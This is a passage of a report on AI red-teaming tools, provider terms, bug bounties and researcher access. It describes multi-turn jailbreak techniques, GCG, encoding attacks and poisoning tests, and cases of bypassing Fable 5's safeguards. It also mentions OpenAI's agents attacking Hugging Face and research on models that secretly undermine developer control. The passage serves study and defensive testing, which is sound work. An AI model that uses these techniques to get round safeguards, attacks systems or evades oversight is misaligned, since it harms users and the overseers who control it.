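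garak uses Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the default attacker for one of its multi-turn attacks. Its default grader, Llama 3 70B, is an open-weight model too. But garak reaches that grader through NIM, NVIDIA's service for running models, so a user who keeps the default needs an NVIDIA account even when the target and attacker both run on a laptop.

Each of the three tools points new users towards its owner's services. This could be a commercial strategy, or the developers may have written their examples with the services they already had available. Users can change the models in all three. Microsoft gives instructions for connecting PyRIT to several companies' services and to Ollama, a program that runs downloaded models locally.

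Other defaults limit what a beginner finds, whichever company's model is involved. Promptfoo generates five tests for each kind of flaw unless the user asks for more. If a flaw appears in one attempt in ten, five independent tests would all miss it 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), although Promptfoo's attack strategies add variations. The tests are in English by default, and Promptfoo says that testing in languages with less training data, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, often reveals weaknesses that developers have fixed in English.

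### Practising without a commercial provider

The email exercise described earlier shows how a provider can remain involved after a class has downloaded its target. Suppose the teacher runs an open-weight model on their own machine and uses Promptfoo to write the emails with planted instructions. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists the test for hidden instructions among those that need the company's own servers.

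That long list includes the tests for bias and harmful content, tests for medical and financial applications, and several security tests. It also includes two of the three attack strategies that Promptfoo applies by default. A user who supplies an OpenAI key or a local model can run many other tests without Promptfoo's servers, but everything on the list requires them. Companies that need to keep everything on their own network can buy an enterprise version.

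Promptfoo also limits free use of the servers. It says that users who reach the limit see a warning or, in some cases, an error that stops further hosted testing. Tests count towards the limit even when users run their own models. Promptfoo also warns that most local models write poor attacks, so a class that avoids the hosted service may get a weaker exercise as well as fewer tests.

A class can do more on its own machines with garak, which has over 190 tests and accepts local models from several sources as targets. Qwen3-4B can generate the attacks on an ordinary processor, though slowly. The class would still need to replace the hosted grader in tests that use one.

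A teacher could move a whole course from commercial to open-weight models and, using only garak, still teach mostly black-box attacks. garak sends prompts to the target and checks the responses in the same way whether the model is a file on a student's laptop or a commercial API. Its developers' examples of flaws include jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and misinformation, all of which a tester can look for without access to the model's internals.

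Promptfoo's tests with "poisoning" in their names target a finished system. One plants false memories in an agent, and another plants documents in the collection that an application searches before it answers. Promptfoo's list includes no test that looks for a backdoor planted during training, and none that removes a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. garak's examples don't include these either.

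Promptfoo offers one method that depends on a model's internals. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses gradients to search for strings of text that make a model comply. It is one of the strategies that run only on Promptfoo's servers, so a student can use it without computing a gradient. This is convenient for testing a product but teaches the student little about how the attack works.

For these tools, the choice of software matters at least as much as the choice of model. Students who want to find backdoors or study activations need open weights and a tool, or their own code, to inspect them.

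The strength of the practice model also affects what students learn. garak's developers compare two OpenAI models on attacks that hide an instruction in an encoding, such as the formats email programs use for attachments. The older model, a variant of GPT-3, was vulnerable to only two of the encodings, probably because it couldn't decode most of the messages. ChatGPT was much more susceptible. A student who practised only on a weak model could wrongly conclude that such attacks rarely work.

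### When the attacker model refuses

Safety training can stop commercial models from writing attacks as well as from answering them. Microsoft notes in its PyRIT example that an unfiltered model works best as the attacker because it doesn't refuse. The example uses a GPT-4o connection labelled "unsafe", which a student with an ordinary account may not have.

The security firm NCC Group had the same issue when it ran PyRIT with models on its own machines. Its *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit* repeats the advice to use only "uncensored" models as attackers. Many such models are free to download. Using one avoids refusals, but it may be less skilled than a stronger commercial model.

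Using a commercial model as the attacker can also put the tester's account at risk. Promptfoo warns that Anthropic and some other providers may disable accounts that generate harmful test cases, and recommends the default OpenAI model. The advice may be sound, but it steers testers to OpenAI, Promptfoo's new owner, and makes it more likely that people testing different products will use the same attacker.

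Refusals can distort a report. In a hypothetical test, a tester asks for 100 attacks about insults and 100 about weapons. The target fails one attack in five on both topics, but the attacker model writes every insult attack and only 20 of the weapons attacks. The grader is also worse at recognising dangerous answers about weapons.

| | Insults | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks requested | 100 | 100 |
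| Attacks the attacker writes | 100 | 20 |
| Attacks that work (20%) | 20 | 4 |
| Share of these the grader recognises | 90% | 50% |
| Failures in the report | 18 | 2 |

The report contains nine times as many failures for insults as for weapons, though the target is equally weak on both. If the tester divides the failures by the attacks requested, the failure rates are 18% for insults and 2% for weapons. Dividing by the attacks actually written gives 18% and 10%, which is closer to the truth but still understates the weapons problem by half.

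A tester can check for the first distortion by counting how many of the requested attacks the attacker wrote on each topic. It is harder to notice an attacker that accepts every request but writes weaker attacks on the topics its maker considers dangerous. To help detect this, the tester could run the same requests through an uncensored model and compare how often each model's attacks work.

The attacker's instructions also limit what it tries. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* describes the method behind garak's Qwen attacker, in which a general-purpose model chooses among seven known techniques, such as presenting a request as fiction or asking for a safe and an unsafe answer together. The model reads each of the target's answers and plans its next message. It can combine and reword the techniques, but it is likely to miss a weakness that none of them exposes, whoever made the model.

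The default run in garak is also small, with five goals drawn at random from a public set of harmful requests and up to five messages for each. Users can replace both the goals and the techniques. Doing so is a good exercise for students because they have to think of an attack that the list leaves out.

Automated tools can also show beginners far more kinds of attack than most people would invent alone. garak's developers label its tests with the techniques that Inie and colleagues gathered from human red teamers, and Promptfoo includes a collection of jailbreaks from a well-known hacker.

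### When a model decides what counts as a success

*LLM as a Judge*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes sending attack prompts to models such as GPT-4 and Mistral, then passing each answer to a grader model whose written instructions define a successful attack. If a prompt asks for a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer, the instructions have to explain what a working one looks like. Otherwise, the grader might accept code that does nothing, or miss an unusual version that works.

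Two of garak's graders can give opposite results for the same answer. One checks only whether the target refused, while the other checks whether the answer contains harmful content that serves the attacker's goal. If the target replies "Sure" and then provides nothing useful, only the refusal grader records a successful attack. Both graders use Llama 3 70B by default, so the difference would come entirely from their instructions.

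Testers who know their subject can correct the grader's instructions. Promptfoo gives the example of a financial assistant that may discuss funds by name but must not recommend particular investments. A tester can write that rule into the grader's guidance, which overrides the default criteria. Beginners are less likely to know when the default criteria are wrong, and may come to define a flaw as whatever the grader flags.

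Using one model in several roles also creates a risk that the grader will miss successful attacks. garak's developers recommend different models for the attacker, target and grader because sharing one "may lead to false negatives". This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. Promptfoo goes against this advice by default, because one setting selects the model for both attacker and grader. NCC Group's test did too, because PyRIT sent the target's answers back to the attacker model for judgment.

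The same problem can arise without any commercial model. In one of its tests, garak uses a small version of GPT-2 as the attacker, trained on conversations that led other models to produce toxic text. Its developers selected those conversations with the same toxicity detector that now grades the results. The attacker has learned to elicit the kinds of toxicity the detector recognises, so any kind it overlooks would be missing from both the attacks and the score.

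Mistakes in grading also change which attacks the tool tries next. If the grader wrongly reports a success, the tool stops before trying a stronger attack. If the grader misses a real success, the attacker may drop an approach that was working.

A grader's misses do more harm when they are concentrated on certain topics than when they are random. Suppose each message has a 20% chance of breaking the target, and the grader misses half of all successes. If the misses are random, a longer conversation gives the grader more chances to detect a success, but if it misses every success on half of the topics, extra messages don't help on those topics.

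| Conversations with a successful attack | 5 messages | 20 messages |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 67% | 99% |
| Reported, if the grader misses half at random | 41% | 88% |
| Reported, if the grader always misses half of the topics | 34% | 49% |

Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation. Repeat attempts would not have exposed this gap. A tester could find such a gap by reading a sample of the answers that the grader passed, including some from every topic.

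### Who owns the tools

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, a platform businesses use to create AI agents. The price is not public. Promptfoo was two years old and had 23 employees. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, it had raised more than $23 million and was reportedly valued at $86 million in 2025.

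OpenAI said it would keep building the open-source project, and The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports a pledge to retain the current licence. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to continue to support a diverse range of providers and models. Neither company's announcement provides for an independent board or specifies who will choose the default model or decide which tests to add.

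Promptfoo still works with models from OpenAI's competitors. Its documentation shows users how to make Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the grader, for example. But it has also become more closely tied to the products of its owner, OpenAI. Users who have signed in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a ChatGPT subscription can use it to write and grade many of the tests without a separate API key. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its own Evals product and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

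An open-source licence gives users some protection, because other developers can copy the code and continue the project if they dislike its direction. However, they could not copy the servers that generate the tests for bias, harmful content and hidden instructions, so they would have to rebuild that service and pay to run it.

The hosted service also raises a confidentiality question, because Promptfoo's servers receive both the prompt and the target's answer when they grade a test. An OpenAI competitor using the service would be sending examples of its own model's failures to a company that OpenAI owns. It can avoid this by choosing another grader and skipping the tests that need the servers.

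OpenAI also sells a managed red-teaming service to large companies. OpenAI's *Red teaming* page forbids customers to use the service to look for vulnerabilities in open-source or other third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. This restriction applies to the paid service, and the page directs other developers to the open-source tool.

There is a good case for company ownership. Models and attacks change every few months, and a testing tool soon becomes outdated unless somebody pays people to maintain it. Webster and D'Angelo argue that OpenAI gives them more resources, along with access to research on the models. This could help them write tests an outside team would not think of.

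NVIDIA and Microsoft also have commercial reasons to keep their tools working. NVIDIA uses garak in NeMo Auditor, a product for checking language models, and Microsoft (2025) built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent that it offers businesses. Students benefit from this work for free. But the companies may focus mostly on the flaws that worry their paying customers, and there may be no customer paying for tests that would embarrass the companies.

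OpenAI's interest in security firms extends beyond Promptfoo. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes vulnerabilities in open-source software. The two companies already work together on Patch the Planet, a Trail of Bits project that helps secure important open-source programs.

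Trail of Bits has just over 100 employees and maintains more than 100 open-source security projects, according to *OpenAI拟收购Trail of Bits，加码网络安全业务* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Its founders started it in 2012 because they thought security companies kept too much knowledge to themselves. A sale to OpenAI would put another independent source of free tools under a model provider's control, though most of the firm's best-known tools test ordinary software. Neither company seems to have announced a deal by early December.

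## What the providers' terms and bug bounties permit

Anyone who tests a commercial model, by hand or with a tool such as Promptfoo, has agreed to the provider's rules. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared those rules for seven systems: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2, Inflection-1, Midjourney v6 and Cohere's Command. They recorded whether outsiders could use an API or see more than the final answer, and whether the company offered a researcher access program, a bug bounty or legal protection for researchers. They also checked whether the company explained how it enforced its rules, whether it justified its actions to users, and whether it heard appeals.

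Longpre and colleagues found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process, and only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. Some companies promised legal protection to people who reported security flaws, but only for traditional problems such as unauthorized account access. After OpenAI read a draft of their paper, it extended its promise to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though they still found the scope unclear.

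Written rules don't show how a company enforces them. Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, although the company had suspended some researchers' accounts. Testers can't count on lax enforcement, because OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to enforce a rule later even if it hasn't done so before.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November and apply to all its services. Individual ChatGPT users also accept the Terms of Use, in force since 1 January. Businesses and developers accept a separate services agreement, whose online version dates from 1 May 2025.

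Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses Claude, including those who use it through another company's product. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. The rules of Anthropic's main bug bounty date from 7 May 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Forbids "circumventing our safeguards" | Forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization" |
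| Adversarial testing | Forbids "unsolicited safety testing" but allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" | Requires authorization if the test involves a jailbreak |
| Using the model for security research | Forbids the "compromise, or breach of another's system" | Allows research on systems that testers own or have permission to test |
| Training other models on the answers | Forbids it for models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's | Forbids it for any AI model without authorization |
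| Publishing results | Private biology bounty requires secrecy | Main bounty requires written confirmation first |
| Suspension | Can suspend business customers without notice if "reasonably necessary" | Can suspend users on suspicion of a violation |
| Appeal | Yes | Longpre and colleagues found no process in March 2024 |

OpenAI does not define "unsolicited". If a researcher sends 500 dangerous requests to GPT-6 and counts the refusals, this is model evaluation, which OpenAI allows, but it is also safety testing that nobody asked for. The researcher cannot tell from the policy how OpenAI would classify it. Both bans were already in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, and OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* mentions no change to them in its summary of the November 2026 revision.

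Anthropic at least tells testers that they can ask for permission. It also says that triggering one of its real-time safeguards does not by itself mean a user has broken the policy, which helps students whose harmless questions set off a classifier.

Anthropic also prohibits using Claude to circumvent "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", which affects the choice of attacker model. A tester who has Claude write jailbreaks for another company's chatbot could break both companies' rules. This may be one reason Promptfoo warns that Anthropic could disable accounts that generate harmful test cases.

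OpenAI's ban on training competing models could also affect red-team research. Since November it has explicitly covered labels, scores and rankings, even when somebody else trains the model. If a university used an OpenAI model to grade jailbreak attempts and published the grades, the ban would cover another company's use of those grades to teach its own chatbot to refuse jailbreak attempts. Researchers might therefore avoid sharing data that could make other companies' models safer.

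Publishing results carries other risks. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, including "reputational harms", which a widely reported jailbreak could cause. OpenAI can close an individual's account if it decides that their use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI". Neither clause mentions research, so a tester has to guess whether either company would apply its clause to a critical paper.

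Since 2024, the two companies' rules for testers have changed in different ways. Anthropic's earlier policy forbade "adversarial testing", according to Longpre and colleagues, while the current one allows jailbreaking with permission. But Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a bug bounty participant is acting in good faith, a phrase Longpre and colleagues criticized.

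OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025) no longer includes the two phrases OpenAI added in 2024. It is now a short page that refers testers to the bug bounty for detailed rules. The policy does not explain how to request authorization for testing, although an OpenAI help article says it does.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. It found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and detail, and identified complications for security research. Testers who compare several companies' models therefore can't assume that permission from one company covers the same test on another's model.

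Developers that release open-weight models, such as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, can impose conditions through their licences. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues noted that Meta could revoke researchers' rights to use Llama 2, although it could hardly remove the model from their computers. Llama 2's licence also ended a user's access if they used the model's output in intellectual property litigation. Meta's newer models may have different terms.

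### Why providers forbid so much

A provider usually cannot tell the intention behind a request. A student and a criminal can send the same prompt, and a broad ban lets the provider act without first proving which one sent it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a similar reason for blocking harmless requests. Anthropic's classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning they block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A small jailbreak may then unblock only the harmless requests inside that margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It knew this would frustrate users but accepted that so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

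OpenAI says that training another model on its output can pass on capabilities without the safeguards. That is a plausible safety reason for banning the practice, but the ban also protects OpenAI's business. OpenAI's terms for individuals use more commercial wording, forbidding the use of output to develop "models that compete with OpenAI".

The main objection to broad bans is that researchers obey them but criminals don't. Longpre and colleagues argue that the bans discourage honest testers from investigating flaws that attackers already exploit. But dropping the bans entirely would make it harder to close an attacker's account before they cause harm. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose exempting researchers who follow agreed rules and keeping the bans for everyone else.

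### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty invites outsiders to report flaws and pays for those that qualify. When OpenAI launched one in April 2023, it excluded problems with what its models say. Bugcrowd, the platform that runs the bounty, explained that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A programmer can often repair a faulty login page in an afternoon, but making a model less biased may take months of research.

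OpenAI's bug bounty rewards originally ranged from $200 to $20,000. The maximum is now $100,000, according to DIGIT. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI had paid rewards for 409 security vulnerabilities by March 2026.

OpenAI (2026) added a separate Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It covers several kinds of flaw:

- hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent, and harmful actions that an agent takes for other reasons
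- answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning
- ways to evade account bans and other platform controls

Ordinary jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

To qualify for a reward, hijacking attacks must work at least half the time. This makes reports easier to check, because an engineer who tries an attack with a 50% success rate five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.5^5). But if a criminal sent an attack that works one time in ten to 1,000 email assistants, about 100 of them would leak their users' data. A tester who cares about the reward has little reason to investigate an attack with such a low success rate.

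OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private programs. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000. Testers have to apply, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. An earlier round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt to make the model answer five dangerous biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The agreement for that round covered every prompt, answer and finding. This secrecy keeps working attacks away from criminals, but also from other testers who could learn from them.

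Anthropic's main bounty pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and the tester must supply a working demonstration. It has also run separate bounties for universal jailbreaks. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one in which testers attacked classifiers before their public release.

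Security researchers can gain professional recognition by citing CVE numbers, public identifiers for known software vulnerabilities, as evidence of what they have found. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy for assigning these numbers. A learner who wants both money and a public record of their work would do better to look for conventional security flaws.

### How Anthropic proposes to score jailbreaks

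In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow.
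- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would get a low score on the first criterion. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

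Comparing models this way is useful because a jailbreak matters less if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But the comparison came from the company whose model was restricted. It would be more convincing if someone without a stake in the result did the scoring.

The table applies the criteria to some hypothetical findings.

| Finding | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
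| A one-line prompt, already online, that unlocks many kinds of cyberattack | High | High | High | High |
| A specialist's secret method for the same attacks, which takes weeks to use | High | High | Low | Low |
| A prompt, already online, that produces racist insults | Low | Low | High | High |
| False legal advice to an ordinary user | None | None | No attack | No attack |
| A classifier that stops a hospital from checking its own software | None | None | No attack | No attack |

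The last two findings could hurt many people, but the scale measures only what an attacker gains. A model that treats speakers of one dialect worse than others could also hurt many people without helping an attacker. A company that relied only on this scale would have no reason to reward testers for finding such flaws.

The scale would also be a poor basis for setting jailbreak rewards. The specialist's new method scores lower than the prompt anyone can copy. That ranking makes sense for deciding which to fix first, but rewards based on it would pay testers less for discovering something new. Anthropic proposes using the scores to decide how urgently to respond and hasn't said it will base rewards on them.

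With the proposal, Anthropic announced a program on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic promises to review submissions, but the announcement doesn't mention payment. The main bounty still directs testers to report other kinds of jailbreaks by email.

### A lecturer, an independent tester and a hired firm

A lecturer who wants thirty students to practise jailbreaking OpenAI's models appears to need an exception to the company's ban on unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI says it grants exceptions to "specific partners" case by case. A teacher's account doesn't lift the restriction, because OpenAI's *Education terms* also forbid bypassing safety measures. Anthropic's policy allows the lecturer to seek authorization, but doesn't guarantee an answer before the course begins.

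OpenAI's agreement for business customers also makes a shared class account difficult, because it bans shared logins and makes the customer responsible for everything its users do. If a student breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the university to suspend that student's access, and can suspend it directly if the university is slow to act. If the university breaks the agreement, OpenAI can suspend the university's access, which could stop the whole class. A lecturer who builds a website that gives students direct access to OpenAI's models may also need OpenAI's approval as an "intermediary".

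The email exercise described earlier is less clearly forbidden, because the students attack an assistant they built. OpenAI might regard this as ordinary product development, which it allows. Anthropic mentions prompt injection in its ban, but as a way of making the model produce "harmful outputs", and a made-up password harms nobody. The lecturer could reasonably defend the exercise under either policy, but using a downloaded model would avoid the question, and a cautious university might insist on it.

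An independent tester has no university or client to negotiate for them. Through its public safety bounty, OpenAI may pay them for reporting a web page that hijacks ChatGPT's agent six times in ten and makes it leak a user's data, but will probably reject a prompt that makes the model write hate speech.

Anthropic would accept the hate-speech prompt by email, but sending it could reveal that the tester had jailbroken Claude without permission. The company seems unlikely to punish people for reports it has asked for. However, its promise not to sue covers research that follows the bounty's rules, which put jailbreaks out of scope. For flaws in scope, Anthropic asks testers not to reveal even that the flaw exists until it gives written permission. A tester who needs to publish to find work may therefore prefer a downloadable model.

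If a bank hires a security firm to test a customer-service chatbot that runs on Claude, the bank can authorize the firm to attack the bank's own software and databases. Anthropic explicitly allows that kind of security research, but the exception is in its rules on breaking into computers, and its ban on jailbreaking is in another part of the policy. The firm may therefore need Anthropic's permission, as well as the bank's, before it tries to jailbreak the model.

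If the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, the bank's agreement with OpenAI forbids it from letting users bypass the model's safety measures. OpenAI can suspend the bank's service for breaking the agreement, so a test could take the chatbot offline for real customers. The bank could also face a larger legal claim, because the agreement's usual protection against claims for lost profits doesn't apply to a customer who breaks this restriction.

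Yet OpenAI clearly expects some customers to test their products. It owns Promptfoo, recommends it to developers and uses GPT-5 as the target in a sample set-up. None of this commits OpenAI to keeping the bank's account open, even if the firm takes it as a sign that OpenAI tolerates routine testing. Before testing on the live account, the bank should get OpenAI's written permission that lists the attacks the firm plans to use.

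## Who gets access through researcher programs

A tester who can't afford a commercial model, or who needs more than an ordinary account allows, can apply to a researcher access program. Some programs give academics free credits or accounts. Others give approved organisations special access for work in biology or cybersecurity. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also made agreements that let a few evaluation groups work inside the companies.

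### Credits, seats and computing time

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined 15 ways for academics to get access to AI models or computing power, based on the programs' public web pages on 19 September. It analysed ten in detail, all of which are for academic or nonprofit researchers. Of the other five, three had passed their deadlines and two were general cloud-computing offers that didn't mention AI.

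In the table, credits pay for computing or API requests, and a seat is an account in a shared workspace. Lavinda used AI models to help classify the programs in two separate passes. The last column gives each pass's answer on whether a researcher needs an institution to do anything more before starting work.

| Program | What it gives | Stated duration | Further step needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits | 365 days | No / unclear |
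| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats | None | Possibly / possibly |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits | None | Unclear / possibly |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Seats | 365 days | Yes / possibly |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits | None | Unclear / unclear |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | A mixture | 365 days, or about 182 for high-risk access | Unclear / possibly |
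| NAIRR pilot, a US public program | Computing time | None | Unclear / unclear |
| University of Toronto award | Credits for Claude | 365 days | No / no |
| Connecticut AI Alliance | Credits | None | Unclear / possibly |
| Stanford HAI grants | Google Cloud credits | None | Unclear / unclear |

Nine of the ten programs state who is eligible, and five accept only certain types of institution. But six don't state how long access lasts, and seven report no measure of use or results. Eight or nine, depending on the pass, show no clear path from winning an award to using it. Only the Toronto award looked straightforward in both passes.

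Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups, but the number of seats doesn't show how many people use them. Lavinda suggests that programs also report how many awards lead to real use, how long that takes, and whether the work continues after 90 days.

The programs also leave researchers unsure what they can publish. Adan and colleagues checked the terms of several in December 2025 and found that none of the commercial ones disclosed its publication rules or renewed access automatically. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies still applied to researchers with free credits, so receiving credits for a jailbreak study doesn't by itself give permission to jailbreak the model.

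A university can also hold up access that a provider has already granted. Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team at a US university she does not name. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific information, and what approval they would need. The IT system created a ticket, but she had no substantive answer after 18 days, and still had none when she published the paper.

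In this case the provider had agreed, so the delay came from the university. A policy that covers free AI tools could also delay a class that wants to use a downloaded model.

Lavinda's evidence has several weaknesses. She worked alone, had access through one of the programs, and took part in the only university case she describes. That case shows that such a delay can happen, but not how often. A program's public terms may also differ from its practice.

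The two classification passes agreed completely on duration, but they agreed on whether a researcher needs a further step for only five of the ten programs. About three would have matched by chance, so Cohen's kappa is 0.28 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Even full agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because Kim and colleagues found that AI models often make the same mistakes.

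Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements for getting into the programs, but she reports that both passes found only three.

### Verified access for biology and cybersecurity

Some programs vet applicants more closely because the model could help them do serious harm. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives specialized access to eligible life-science organisations. Its high-risk access lasts half as long as its standard access, so those users must seek approval more often.

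In cybersecurity, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies and open-source maintainers access to a powerful Claude model to find flaws in important programs. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks users' identities before letting them do more security work with its models.

People in these programs mainly use the model to test other software or do biology research. They may notice weaknesses in the model, but finding them isn't why the provider admits them. OpenAI's private biology bounty is closer to red teaming because the people it accepts attack the model itself, though they have to keep their findings secret.

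Verified access could still affect who learns to find certain flaws. If a provider turns off a safeguard classifier only for approved biologists, the people who gain experience with the flaws behind it could mostly be those who already work for approved organisations, and secrecy rules would make it harder for them to teach others.

### Designing a test without controlling the equipment

Free access can still leave testers dependent on whoever supplies it. Adan and colleagues propose a framework called PAAI (Power, Access, Adequacy, Independence) for judging an evaluator's position. Power consists of design authority, which means deciding what a test covers and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, money and model access the test needs.

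Access covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources. A test is adequate if it is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the model. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, repeat their tests and publish the results without anyone else's approval.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African projects from late 2022 to 2025. Three were safety tests, five measured models' abilities, and four examined risks in medicine or education. They relied on public documents, and three of the researchers classified each project separately before agreeing on a classification.

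| Who designed the work | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | A joint government test in ten languages; a medical chatbot study; an ultrasound study | None in the joint test; not assessed in the others |
| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in a joint test of agents | Minimal |
| African team | Outsiders | Uhura; AfroBench; IrokoBench | Partial |
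| African team | Shared | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird AI; SAfriSenti | High |
| African team | No models run | A critique of a medical test; a review of AI in universities | Independent as criticism only |

In Uhura, the African research community Masakhane translated two English question sets into six African languages and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several co-authors worked there. The team chose the questions and published its results, but it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended the work by withdrawing access. IrokoBench, which covers 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of support, each with its own application. Teams in this position can finish one study but may be unable to repeat it when a new model comes out.

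The two most independent teams worked without expensive equipment of their own. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end processors. The South African team behind SAfriSenti used university computers and paid cloud services, and had volunteers label its data. Both teams had limited resources, but no provider restricted what they could publish.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of their result follows from their definitions. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so teams without equipment were bound to score lower. Their classification also involves some judgment. They count Lelapa's free credits from Microsoft as partial control of the resources, but put AfroBench and IrokoBench, which also used company credits, under outside control. Reclassifying those two projects wouldn't change the main finding, because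 all three scored "partial" for independence.

The researchers found a similar division of work among governments. An international network of AI safety institutes published three joint testing exercises, held between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya went from marking answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform.

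Reliance on commercial providers doesn't fully explain this division of work. In the second exercise, Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which other members could have downloaded if they had enough computing power. Using a downloadable model therefore doesn't guarantee that every member practises running the test. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models or agreed to specialise in other work.

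In the third exercise, automated graders disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the grader, and usually did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice these errors had the least control over the graders. But poor grading can also affect countries with more control. Japan was one of the leaders in the second exercise, yet the automated grader disagreed with humans most often on Japanese, 18.9% of the time.

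Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. They also want providers to offer renewable, multi-year access. Those changes would give a tester from Kenya practice in running an evaluation as well as writing questions for it.

### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside groups have often tested models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some risks arise during training or when a company uses an unreleased model internally. Its examples include the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September 2026, after details of the attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic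 had already made a similar promise.

OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors that month. Its principles included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. OpenAI chose them without an open application round of the kind that credit programs use.

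The table summarises their work, based on the assessors' announcements and on Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's descriptions.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, copies saved during training, training data and monitoring systems |
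| Goodfire | Training problems that show up inside a model | The model's internals |
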